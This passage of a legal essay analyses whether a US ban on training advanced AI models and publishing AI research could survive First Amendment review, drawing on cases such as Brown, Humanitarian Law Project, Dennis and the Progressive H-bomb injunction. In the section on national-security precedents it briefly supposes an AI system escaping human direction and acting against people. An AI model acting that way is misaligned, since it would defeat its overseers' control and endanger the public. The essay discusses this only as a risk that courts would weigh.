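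A majority of the Supreme Court adopted his sentence in *Church of Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993). After a Santeria church leased land in Hialeah, Florida, and planned to practice there, the city banned ritual animal sacrifice, citing public health and cruelty to animals. It still allowed hunting, fishing and pest extermination. The Court concluded that the city's interests were not compelling in this context because the city had restricted religious killing and made no similar effort against other killing that caused the same harms.

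The research ban has a gap much like the one in *Florida Star*. Section 3 of the example statute forbids publishing weights or transferring them to another person, but section 4 forbids only publishing a method. A scientist barred from posting a covered method online could apparently still email it to a foreign laboratory. A judge might ask why Congress would allow that if its purpose were really to prevent extinction. Closing the gap would remove this objection, but it would also extend the ban to private conversations between scientists.

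Passing the research ban alone would weaken the government's case. Congress would be restricting speech about advanced AI while letting companies build it, which is close to what Hialeah did. The research ban looks more like part of a serious program if Congress enacts it together with the training ban.

A less obvious gap in the training ban is that it probably doesn't apply to federal agencies. Under Section 2, "no person" shall train a covered model, and courts presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes the federal government, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). The government could respond that Congress forbids private citizens to build nuclear weapons while the military keeps thousands. That comparison works if the danger depends on who controls the model. But many supporters of a ban believe that nobody can control such a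 model. If they are right, an agency's model threatens everyone as much as a company's, and the exemption contradicts the reason for the law.

A challenger would have a weaker argument in objecting that Congress has not banned other possible causes of extinction. In *Williams-Yulee*, the Court said that a state may start with its most pressing concerns and need not solve every part of a problem at once. The same reasoning should let Congress address AI without first dealing with other threats, such as asteroids.

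### The federal government's position in 2026

The decision in *Florida Star* also depended partly on the government's own behavior. The newspaper had copied the victim's name from a report that the sheriff's department had left in its pressroom. The Court thought the state could hardly punish a newspaper for repeating what the government itself had released.

Challengers to an AI ban would look for a similar contradiction, and they could quote President Trump's statements from September 2026. He said on September 26 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," and on September 29 he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* and the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. He also signed an accord on superintelligence that day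 with the leaders of six technology companies. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, but it is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

These statements suggest that the president did not think the danger justified compulsory limits, though they do not deny that extinction would be terrible. A challenger would ask why a court should restrict speech over a threat that the government had chosen to manage through promises. The government's lawyers could cite two events as evidence that it took advanced AI seriously as a security problem. In late September, the United States agreed with China on a channel for discussing AI incidents. On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,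 to head a "Super Intelligence Force," according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*.

*Agee* helps the government somewhat here. Agee argued that the State Department had rarely revoked passports on security grounds, so it lacked the power it claimed. The Supreme Court answered that few travelers had posed such a danger, and that the department had acted consistently when one did. It contrasted this with *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), in which officials had denied passports to some Communists and issued them to others. The dispute was about whether Congress had authorized the policy, so neither case settles how past conduct affects a compelling interest. Still, the government could use the same reasoning to argue that it had banned no earlier AI model because none had been dangerous enough. That argument would help less against a record of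 the president considering limits and publicly refusing them.

How much the record matters would depend on how the ban became law. If Trump changed his mind and signed it, perhaps after a serious accident, the government could say that new evidence had changed its assessment, and judges would probably give the old quotations little weight. A ban passed over his veto would be harder to defend. The Justice Department might refuse to defend it, as it refused in 2011 to keep defending the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. Lawyers for the House of Representatives defended that law instead and lost in the Supreme Court. In an AI case, the House's lawyers would have to argue that the nation's survival was at stake even though the president, who receives the intelligence briefings, disagreed.

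### Whether a single state could claim the interest

A state could not easily rely on national security, which is mainly a federal responsibility, but protecting residents from death is among the oldest functions of state government. In his separate opinion in the COVID-19 case, Justice Kavanaugh repeated Chief Justice Roberts's view that the Constitution entrusts the people's health and safety principally to elected state officials, though he still voted to block New York's limits. Extinction would kill all of a state's residents, so a state has as good a reason to prevent it as Congress does.

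A state's difficulty is that its law could do little to prevent extinction. Ohio can claim the interest if it is defined as human survival in general. If it is defined as only the reduction in risk that Ohio's own law achieves, it might be close to nothing, because developers could train the same model in Indiana. California would have a better argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there, but either company could move, and a California law would not stop a developer in China.

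A state could respond that governments often address large problems in small steps. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue over greenhouse gases from new American cars, even though those cars produced a modest share of the world's emissions. But that decision concerned the right to sue. Cutting one source of emissions also reduces warming at least slightly, while a state AI law might not reduce the risk of extinction at all if a developer moved its training run to another state.

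Federal officials might also oppose the state in court, as the Justice Department did when it joined xAI's suit against Colorado. The state could disagree with the federal government about the danger, but it would be asking a judge to restrict speech because of a worldwide threat that the federal government had decided to handle without a ban.

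## What proof courts demand when harm is uncertain

A court that accepts human survival as a compelling interest will next ask for proof that advanced AI threatens it. The amount of proof judges want varies widely. The Supreme Court has struck down some speech restrictions because the studies behind them showed only a weak correlation, and has upheld others on little more than the predictions of Congress and security officials. Courts use the term "predictive judgment" for a legislature's or agency's conclusion about future harm. A government defending an AI ban would have to rely on such judgments, because it would have to act before any extinction occurred.

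### Video games and false medals

A 2005 California law fined shops up to $1,000 for selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck it down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The state relied mainly on studies by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few others. The Court found the studies did not show that the games cause minors to act aggressively. At best, they showed a correlation between violent entertainment and tiny effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. Anderson had testified that the effects were about as large as those of violent television. He also admitted that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and from a picture of a gun.

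California conceded that it could not prove a direct causal link. It argued that a legislature may choose between competing studies and predict the harm, and it cited *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994). In that case, the Court told judges to defer to Congress's predictions about the future of broadcast television. The majority replied that the Court had applied intermediate scrutiny in *Turner*. Under strict scrutiny, the state "bears the risk of uncertainty," so "ambiguous proof will not suffice."

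In dissent, Justice Breyer also applied strict scrutiny but would have upheld the law. He attached lists of journal articles on both sides and argued that when experts disagree, elected legislators should decide. The majority answered that Breyer admitted he could not say which side was right.

*Brown* is the best precedent for anyone challenging an AI ban. California lost even though it had studies of children who had played violent video games, and the government could have no comparable studies of AI causing human extinction. But California lost partly because researchers had looked for the harm and found very little. The government could argue that a lack of direct evidence means less when researchers have had no way to collect any.

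The *Brown* majority also recalled earlier alarms over dime novels, films and comic books. Barthold likewise calls the current fear of AI the latest in a long line of panics over new communications technologies. Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, voted against California in *Brown* because its law was too vague, but warned that courts should not assume a new technology is the same as an older one they know. His warning fits advanced AI better than video games, because the fear that AI will act on its own has no parallel in the alarm over comic books.

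*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) struck down the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to falsely claim to have received a military decoration. Alvarez had said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, accepted that protecting the medal's integrity was a compelling interest. But he required a "direct causal link" between the restriction and the injury, and found no evidence that false claims had lowered the public's opinion of real medals. He also thought that ridicule and a public database of recipients would deal with the problem. Two more justices agreed that the law was invalid but applied a less demanding test, so no majority adopted Kennedy's causal requirement.

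Kennedy could ask for evidence of harm because people had been lying about medals for generations. A challenger to the example statute could similarly point out that developers have been training models with more than 10^25 operations for several years without causing human extinction. The government would answer that the danger comes from much more capable models, but that is again a prediction.

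### Terrorist groups and TikTok

The plaintiffs in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to settle disputes peacefully under international law. The State Department had designated the PKK a terrorist organization, so federal law banned giving it material support, including training and expert advice. Justice Breyer objected in dissent that the government had no evidence that such lessons would lead to violence.

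The government relied on a 1996 finding by Congress that any contribution to such a group helps it commit crimes, an affidavit from a State Department official who agreed, and the PKK's history, including an insurgency that had killed more than 22,000 people. The Court accepted the predictions that free training could let the group spend its own resources on violence and could give it legitimacy that would help it recruit. It also accepted that the group might use negotiations to buy time for new attacks, and that American help might anger allies such as Turkey.

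In *Humanitarian Law Project*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" when it tries to prevent imminent harms in foreign affairs and national security. His opinion did not use the words "strict scrutiny," and lawyers disputed for years whether the Court had applied it. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Court described *Humanitarian Law Project* as a case that demanded strict scrutiny. The government can therefore cite it as an example of predictions satisfying that standard.

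The TikTok law also rested on predictions. It gave ByteDance, the app's Chinese owner, until January 19, 2025, to sell the app. The government feared that China would collect data on about 170 million American users and secretly manipulate the videos they saw. It admitted it had no specific intelligence showing that China had manipulated TikTok's content in the United States.

The appeals court assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the law. It relied on officials' sworn statements about China's past theft of American data and the Chinese government's power over companies. It also cited evidence that ByteDance had censored content outside China at Beijing's request, and did not think the government had to wait for China to do the same in America. The court gave weight to years of work by Congress and two presidents, including long negotiations in which officials considered and rejected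 TikTok's own security plan.

The Supreme Court affirmed with no dissents, but it used intermediate scrutiny and relied only on the danger to users' data. The Court thought the government could reasonably infer that China might use TikTok to get that data, even if China had not yet done so. Other courts may still follow the appeals court's strict scrutiny analysis, but the Supreme Court did not endorse it.

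Justice Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He seriously doubted that the law was content-neutral and could therefore avoid strict scrutiny. But he thought that preventing a foreign adversary from harvesting Americans' data was a compelling interest and that the law seemed appropriately tailored, because officials had spent years exploring alternatives. He did not know whether the law would work, since China might use another app for surveillance. He also welcomed the Court's refusal to rely on classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers had not seen.

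Gorsuch's opinion gives some support to both sides in an AI case. Although he usually insists on strict protection for speech, he was willing to uphold a law whose success he could not predict. But he wrote only for himself, and cautioned that he had had only a few days to consider the case. He was also weighing an ordinary intelligence threat, with evidence that both sides could examine, so the government could not count on winning his vote with a classified briefing about extinction.

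Some scholars think the Court was too lenient in the TikTok case. Valeska, whose counts showed challengers winning more often under intermediate scrutiny, argues that the decision shows how quickly courts can return to deference. If Valeska is right, it shows how judges behave when faced with a security claim and a deadline, and an AI case could easily involve both.

### What separates these cases

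National security is the most obvious difference between *Brown* and the TikTok case. Judges often defer to the executive branch on foreign threats because it has intelligence and experience that they lack. That reason is weaker for AI, because companies and universities employ most of the specialists who understand advanced models, and many of them could testify for either side. An intelligence agency would have an advantage in judging what China might do with a stolen model, but much less of one in judging whether a model would obey its developer.

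The two security cases also involved a foreign adversary with a record of hostile acts. The PKK had killed people and China had stolen data, so the court had to predict only that each would continue. Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction and acts against people, involves no comparable adversary. With no such record to rely on, the government would have to show that a future system would probably have dangerous capabilities, would use them against humans, and could overcome any attempt to stop it. If a judge thought the first had a 50 percent chance of being true, and each of the others a 50 percent chance if those before it were true, the chance of all three would be 12.5 percent.

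The research ban would have trouble even if a judge accepted that the threat was real. The law in *Humanitarian Law Project* covered only work done in coordination with a designated group or under its direction, so Roberts's opinion did not extend to independent speech. A scientist who posts a paper online is speaking independently, and so, arguably, is a developer who posts weights. A law against giving weights to listed foreign organizations would be much closer to the precedent.

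Congressional findings help, but the Court does not treat them as proof. Congress found in the Stolen Valor Act that false claims damage the meaning of medals, and the government still lost *Alvarez*. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), the Court wrote that deference to a legislative finding "cannot limit judicial inquiry when First Amendment rights are at stake." A one-paragraph statement that superintelligence might kill everyone would therefore add little. Congress would do better to hold hearings, question skeptics and explain why it rejected weaker measures, as the government could show it had done with TikTok.

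The Court has also said that some claims need less evidence than others. In *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), it upheld Missouri's limits on campaign contributions, which were $1,075 for the highest state offices. The state had little evidence: an affidavit from a state senator, some newspaper reports of suspicious donations, and a referendum in which 74 percent of voters had supported limits. The Court thought this was enough because the required evidence varies with the "novelty and plausibility" of the government's justification, and people had long understood that large donations can corrupt politicians.

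The claim that AI could cause human extinction is very novel, so under *Shrink Missouri* the government would need more evidence than Missouri did. The Court also reviewed Missouri's contribution limits under a somewhat easier test than strict scrutiny. The government could make its claim less novel by breaking it into familiar parts. Judges already believe that software can break into computers and that people sometimes lose control of complex machines, but they would need far more evidence to believe that these problems could cause human extinction.

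### When experts disagree

Legislatures have more freedom to act on disputed science when no speech is involved. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Court upheld a federal ban on one method of abortion, although doctors disagreed about whether that method was sometimes the safest for the woman. The majority said legislatures have wide discretion in areas of medical and scientific uncertainty. It still reviewed Congress's factual findings and concluded that some were wrong. For example, Congress had found that no medical school taught the method, but trial testimony showed that some did.

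*Carhart* applied a test specific to abortion, which the Court abandoned in 2022, but the Court still uses the case's principle about uncertainty. It repeated that principle in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), when it upheld Tennessee's ban on puberty blockers and hormones for transgender minors under the lenient test used for most legislation. Disagreement among experts therefore helps the government under a lenient test but hurts it under strict scrutiny, as *Brown* showed. Congress could choose which AI researchers to believe if a court treated the training ban as a regulation of conduct, but it probably could not do so for the research ban.

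*Chiles* shows that a professional consensus may not be enough either. Colorado barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, a practice known as conversion therapy. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law as it applied to her. The lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct and applied the most lenient test. On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for Chiles. It held that the law, as applied to her, restricted speech based on viewpoint, because she could help a client accept a gay identity but not help one who wanted to change it.

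According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Jackson wrote in dissent that Colorado and 25 other states had acted on the medical profession's "broad consensus" that conversion therapy is ineffective and harmful. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, answered that medical opinion changes. He pointed out that American psychiatrists listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952, and that on Colorado's theory a state could then have barred counselors from telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. He wrote that the prevailing standard of care cannot set the limit on what counselors may say in the future.

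The Court did not decide whether Colorado's law could survive strict scrutiny, and sent the case back to the lower courts. The law professor Erwin Chemerinsky criticizes this in SCOTUSblog, noting that the majority did not find that the law served a compelling interest, despite evidence that the therapy causes harm. *Chiles* therefore holds only that expert consensus does not lower the level of scrutiny. A court could still use that consensus as evidence when applying strict scrutiny. There is no such consensus about AI, since surveys of researchers find a wide range of estimates of the risk.

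Justice Kagan's separate opinion in *Chiles* is more encouraging for the government. She and Justice Sotomayor agreed that Colorado had discriminated by viewpoint, but thought that a content-based law that was neutral between viewpoints would raise "a different and more difficult question." She wrote that the Court is often less strict when there is no realistic possibility that officials are suppressing ideas they dislike. The research ban might qualify for this more lenient treatment because it forbids technical methods while letting people argue for or against advanced AI, but only two justices took Kagan's view.

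### Weighing a small chance of an enormous loss

In 1949 a jury convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). Chief Justice Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted a formula from Judge Learned Hand's appeals court opinion in the case. Under that formula, a court had to decide whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justified the restriction on speech needed to avoid the danger.

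The formula is an expected-value calculation. Call the size of the loss *L*, the probability that it will happen without the restriction *p*, and the cost of restricting speech *B*. Discounting the loss by its improbability means multiplying *L* by *p*, so the restriction is justified when:

*p* × *L* > *B*

This assumes that the restriction removes the danger completely. If it only lowers the probability from *p* to *q*, the benefit is smaller, and the condition becomes:

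(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *B*

For extinction, *L* is at least the 8 billion people now alive. The table applies the formula to three values of *p*. The first two are close to estimates from surveys of AI researchers and skilled forecasters, and the third represents a firm skeptic's estimate.

| Probability of extinction without a ban | Expected deaths prevented if the ban removes all the risk | Expected deaths prevented if the ban removes 1% of the risk |
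|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | 4 million |
| 0.4% | 32 million | 320,000 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 800 |

The skeptic's estimate is 5,000 times lower than the first one, but using it makes almost no difference to the result. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, an expected loss of 80,000 lives comes to about $1 trillion, and few judges would say that a ban on publishing some technical papers does more harm than that. The expected loss falls below one life only if the probability is below one in 8 billion. A government could use the same arithmetic to justify banning research on viruses, or books that might inspire someone to start a nuclear war.

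A challenger could use the same calculation against the ban, arguing that advanced AI might help stop an engineered pandemic and that banning it would raise the risk of extinction by 0.001 percent. In the skeptic's case, that would cancel the entire benefit of the ban. The judge would then have to decide the case by comparing two tiny probabilities that no one can measure.

Counting delay does not help much. Judge Richard Posner proposed a more elaborate version of the formula in 1986, under which the government may restrict speech when:

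*V* + *E* < *P* × *L* / (1 + *i*)^*n*

Here *V* is the value of the speech lost, *E* is the loss from legal mistakes, *P* is the probability of harm, *i* is a yearly discount rate, and *n* is the number of years before the harm occurs. At a 3 percent discount rate, a 5 percent chance of 8 billion deaths in 50 years still counts as about 91 million deaths today.

Under *Dennis*, the probability of harm could matter very little. Vinson wrote that Congress could act against an attempted revolution even if it was "doomed from the outset" because the revolutionaries were too few or too weak. In dissent, Justice Douglas thought American Communists had too little support for their speech to pose a serious danger.

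### From probability to imminence

The Court replaced this approach in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, said at a rally that the Klan might take revenge if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. The Court cited *Dennis* without saying that it was overruling it, but courts no longer use the *Dennis* formula for political advocacy.

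Under *Brandenburg*, the size of a harm cannot make up for its being distant or unlikely. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court reversed an antiwar protester's conviction for saying that the crowd would take the street later, because he had at most called for illegal action at some indefinite future time.

A ban on publishing AI research would fail the *Brandenburg* test because the harm would not be imminent. Someone who read a banned paper would still need money, chips and months of training to build a dangerous model. But *Brandenburg* applies to speech that urges people to break the law, which a technical paper does not do. In the 1979 *Progressive* case, a federal judge blocked a magazine from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design, although no explosion was imminent. The ban would therefore face strict scrutiny instead, though judges could still borrow the idea that a distant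 harm does not justify censorship.

Whether the government should have to show imminent harm before restricting a technical paper depends on why imminence matters. Justice Brandeis gave the classic explanation in *Whitney v. California* (1927): if there is time to expose a bad idea through discussion, the remedy is more speech. That works for a Klan leader's speech, since listeners can change their minds, but it works badly for a technical method, because criticism does not stop the method from working. The challenger would reply that if building a dangerous model takes months and a large data center, the government can use that time to look for the data center instead of restricting the paper.

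### A minimum probability

A supporter of the *Dennis* formula could repair it by having courts ignore any risk below a set probability. With a minimum of 1 percent, courts would consider only the 5 percent estimate in the table. This would stop the government from justifying censorship with a one-in-a-billion disaster, while still letting courts consider dangers that are serious but not imminent. Judges would also find the dispute easier to understand, since both sides would be arguing about one number.

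One problem with this fix is that a probability depends on the period it covers. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.05 percent a year. The same danger would therefore meet a 1 percent minimum if the government measured it over the century, but not if the challenger measured it by year. A court would have to choose a period, and nothing in the First Amendment suggests one.

A minimum would also not limit the formula once a risk exceeded it. A one percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so any danger that met the minimum would still justify almost any ban that removed it. The court would need a separate rule to protect speech, such as the least-restrictive-means requirement. It could also apply the minimum to the reduction in risk, requiring a ban to lower the probability of extinction by at least one percentage point. The training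 ban might meet that standard if the danger were high, but banning a single paper would almost certainly reduce the risk by too little.

A more basic difficulty is deciding whose estimate to use. If the minimum were 1 percent, the government could look for an expert who estimated 2 percent. Federal judges screen scientific testimony under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which directs them to consider whether anyone has tested a method and how often it is wrong. Nobody can test a forecast of extinction this way. Insisting on a proven method would exclude every estimate of an unprecedented disaster, including a correct one. Without that requirement, a judge would have little basis for choosing between 2 percent and 0.002 percent.

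The most workable version might be a minimum level of danger that judges apply without assigning it a number. The government would have to show that the danger was substantial, using evidence that specialists on both sides could examine, before the judge considered how well the law fit. This is close to what *Turner* requires under intermediate scrutiny, where Congress must draw reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. But the majority in *Brown* refused to let California use that standard under strict scrutiny, so the government would have to persuade the Court that *Humanitarian Law Project* created an exception to *Brown* broad enough to cover AI.

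### Whether extinction is too speculative

Kogan thinks the government would fail strict scrutiny. He starts from the May 2023 statement in which hundreds of public figures warned of extinction from AI, and considers the risk too speculative to justify limits on protected speech. He welcomes this result because he thinks it would stop unnecessary regulation from depriving Americans of important technology.

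*Brown* supports him on the law, because a state that must bear the risk of uncertainty will usually lose when the harm is speculative. But better evidence of danger could undermine his conclusion. He is also concerned with what AI systems produce, and a limit on training restricts that less directly.

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) worries about the same conflict, warning that the consequences for lawmaking and for humanity could be dire if scholars who consider AI outputs protected speech are right. Unlike Kogan, he denies that protection, which would spare the government from having to prove extinction risk under strict scrutiny.

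Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are more optimistic that the government could win even under strict scrutiny. They point out that the Court in *Humanitarian Law Project* did not require the government to prove that either terrorist group in the case planned an imminent attack on the United States. In their view, speculative future harms could therefore support a compelling interest. Aaron Scher also co-wrote the draft treaty that would ban large training runs.

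They also compare publishing a dangerous model to training terrorists. Help of any kind lets a terrorist group spend its own resources on violence, and a freely available model would likewise save dangerous people time and money. The economic comparison is reasonable, but it omits two limits in Roberts's opinion. He called deference appropriate when the government seeks to prevent "imminent harms," and he excluded independent speech. The first limit may not matter much, since the government had identified no particular attack. The second is a serious obstacle to a ban on publishing model weights.

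Mark and Scher think some judges would find loss of control too abstract, while AI-assisted biological weapons would fit *Humanitarian Law Project* more easily. This seems right, because biological weapons already exist and some groups have tried to get them. The judge would have to predict only that a capable model would help such a group succeed, which is similar to predicting that training would help the PKK.

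They are more cautious about restricting research. They expect courts to treat a system for classifying AI papers as a prior restraint, which the government could defend only by proving direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They see no clear precedent for upholding such a restraint because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, whose destructive power the government could prove. They expect a licensing system for releasing models to raise fewer problems if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and if the government had to justify each refusal. The weights ban has no such procedure for a developer who wants to publish.

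Relying on biological weapons would also change the government's case from preventing extinction to preventing mass death. An engineered disease could kill millions without threatening the species, and preventing those deaths would surely be a compelling interest. But a judge who accepted that interest would ask why the ban covered models with no useful knowledge of biology. The government could answer that the most capable models threaten humanity in other ways, but it would then still have to prove loss of control.

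## Cases on publishing dangerous information

The government needs stronger proof to stop a publication in advance than to punish someone for it afterward. Courts presume that these advance bans, called prior restraints, are unconstitutional. In 1979, a federal judge nonetheless stopped a magazine from publishing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, because he thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war. Supporters of an AI ban make a similar argument, so they have good reason to cite his decision.

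### Why prior restraints face a harder test

Someone charged with a crime for publishing can argue at trial that the law violates the First Amendment, and by then the public has already read the work. A publisher who disobeys a court order not to publish usually can't defend against a contempt charge by arguing that the order was unconstitutional. The publisher therefore has to stay silent while the case continues, even if the order is wrong. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of Martin Luther King Jr. and other marchers who had ignored an injunction, without deciding whether the injunction was constitutional.

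The example statute relies on criminal penalties, so a prosecution under the research ban would face strict scrutiny rather than the harder standard for prior restraints. But a prosecution could not recall weights that a developer had already posted. If officials learned of a planned release, they would want an injunction and would have to justify a prior restraint. Their request would be weaker because the example statute has no clause authorizing injunctions.

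### Troop ships and the Pentagon Papers

Jay Near published a Minneapolis newspaper that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. A state law let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers, and a judge shut down Near's. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down the law by a vote of 5 to 4. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the chief purpose of press freedom is to prevent prior restraints, but he allowed for exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper in wartime from publishing the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops.

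The troop exception was dicta, meaning the Court did not need it to decide the case, since Near had written about local corruption. Later courts have still relied on it. The exception also describes a particular kind of danger, in which an enemy who learns when a ship sails can send a submarine to meet it within days, without doing any research of its own.

In 1971, the New York Times and the Washington Post began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The government asked for injunctions, arguing that it had to show only a "grave and irreparable" danger. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the Court ruled for the newspapers by 6 to 3, four days after hearing the case. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said that the government had not met its heavy burden, but did not explain what would have. All nine justices wrote separately.

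Justice Stewart's opinion, which Justice White joined, contains the test that lawyers now cite. Stewart agreed with the government that some of the documents should stay secret, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people." Only two justices adopted that wording, but Justices Black and Douglas opposed such injunctions altogether, and Justice Brennan's standard was at least as strict. Five justices would therefore have refused an injunction if the government had proved less than that, at least where Congress had not authorized one.

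Brennan came closest to discussing a threat to human survival. He was willing to assume that modern weapons might justify, even in peacetime, suppressing information that "would set in motion a nuclear holocaust." The government had not claimed that publishing the Pentagon Papers would do that. Even for a temporary restraining order, he would have required the government to prove that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause an event comparable to endangering a ship already at sea. He objected that the government's whole case rested on what publication "could," "might" or "may" do.

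Under either standard, the size of the harm cannot make up for a low probability, as it can under the *Dennis* formula. Extinction would be irreparable, but a government that puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5 percent could hardly show that one paper would surely cause it, or cause it immediately. Strict scrutiny can be easier to satisfy, since the Court in *Humanitarian Law Project* accepted predictions without requiring proof of every step.

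White wrote that the government might still be able to convict a newspaper of a crime for publishing the same material, even though it had failed to justify an injunction. He also limited his objection to cases without "legislation by Congress, based on its own investigations and findings." An AI statute that contained serious findings and authorized injunctions would put the government in a better position than it had in 1971. In the hydrogen bomb case eight years later, the government had a statute that authorized injunctions.

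### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, worked out a description of how a hydrogen bomb operates and said he had used only public information. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print it as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It." The editors wanted to show that nuclear secrecy was ineffective and kept citizens from debating weapons policy. On February 27, 1979, the managing editor sent the Department of Energy a copy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

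The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines Restricted Data as "all data" about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except data that officials have declassified. The definition is broad enough to cover facts that a private citizen works out alone. The Act forbids anyone to disclose this data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It also allows the government to seek an injunction.

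Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical work on the first atomic bombs, swore an affidavit for the government. He said that the article described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons, and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons program knew this design. The secretaries of state and defense warned that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread. The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the information in public sources. In an affidavit for the magazine, the physicist Theodore Postol used a published article by Bethe as a source. *The United States vs. The Progressive* excerpts another statement, according to which official secrecy is unsuccessful and "obstructs the advancement of scientific knowledge."

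In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren considered appointing his own panel of experts, but decided that it would only add to the opinions he already had. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public. He thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. Only five countries had the weapon about 26 years after the first American test. Warren recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of the nuclear chain reaction, and that no other physicist noticed for about a year.

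Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical, the government had given no convincing reason why they endangered security, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act had applied. He also saw no plausible reason why people needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He gave the two sides a few hours to agree to mediation. When they did not, he issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the secret portions of the article, and he believed this was the first order of its kind in American history.

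The injunction lasted about six months. In May, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on thermonuclear weapons on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Warren kept the injunction in place anyway. On September 16, another Madison newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, described much of the same design. The government dropped the case the next day. By The Progressive's account, Morland's article became its cover story that November.

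### Comparing the two mistakes

Warren admitted that wrongly stopping the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights." But a mistake in the other direction "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all," and the dead cannot publish anything. He called this difference the "disparity of risk." His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The judge cannot be sure whether publication will lead to a catastrophe, so either ruling could be a mistake.
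2. If the judge wrongly blocks publication, people lose some freedom of speech, but a later court or Congress can restore it.
3. If the judge wrongly allows publication, a vast number of people may die, and nobody can correct that.
4. A judge who cannot rule out either mistake should avoid the one that is permanent and far worse.

Replace nuclear war with human extinction and publication with training a model, and this becomes the case for the training ban.

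The argument's main weakness is that its fourth step ignores probability, so, like the *Dennis* formula, it could justify a ban over a tiny chance of catastrophe. Warren partly avoided this problem by making detailed findings about what the article would add to public knowledge. An AI ban would need similar findings, because comparing mistakes cannot supply them.

Even Warren's findings were mostly about what the article "could" do, the kind of reasoning Brennan had rejected. Warren said his ruling also met Stewart's test. He counted the faster spread of hydrogen bombs as the damage, which could begin as soon as a foreign scientist read the article, although a nuclear war might come decades later or never. The government could argue in the same way that an AI paper does immediate damage by speeding up work on dangerous models. Stewart's test would then do little to protect science, since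 almost any useful paper speeds up someone's work.

The second step was fairly accurate in Warren's case. The magazine ran the article in its November issue instead of in May as planned, a delay of six months. The harm from a mistaken AI ban would be much harder to reverse. Researchers might leave the field, and a court that later lifted the ban could not recover the discoveries they would have made. If advanced AI would have produced new medicines, some patients would also die waiting for them. Extinction would still be a far greater loss, but a court would have to weigh it against lost discoveries and possible deaths, not only a temporary loss of speech.

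In the third step, Warren could take the danger of hydrogen bombs as given, because the United States had tested them for decades and nobody doubted that one could destroy a city. The experts disagreed only about how much the article would help other countries. With AI, experts also disagree about whether a future system could kill everyone, or would try to. Warren also judged the technical portions of a single article that he had read, while the research ban would cover every future paper that met its definition.

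Later events give little support to Warren's fear about Morland's article. India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested hydrogen bombs, though outside experts have questioned India's claim, and no public evidence connects either program to the article. One good outcome doesn't prove that the risk was negligible.

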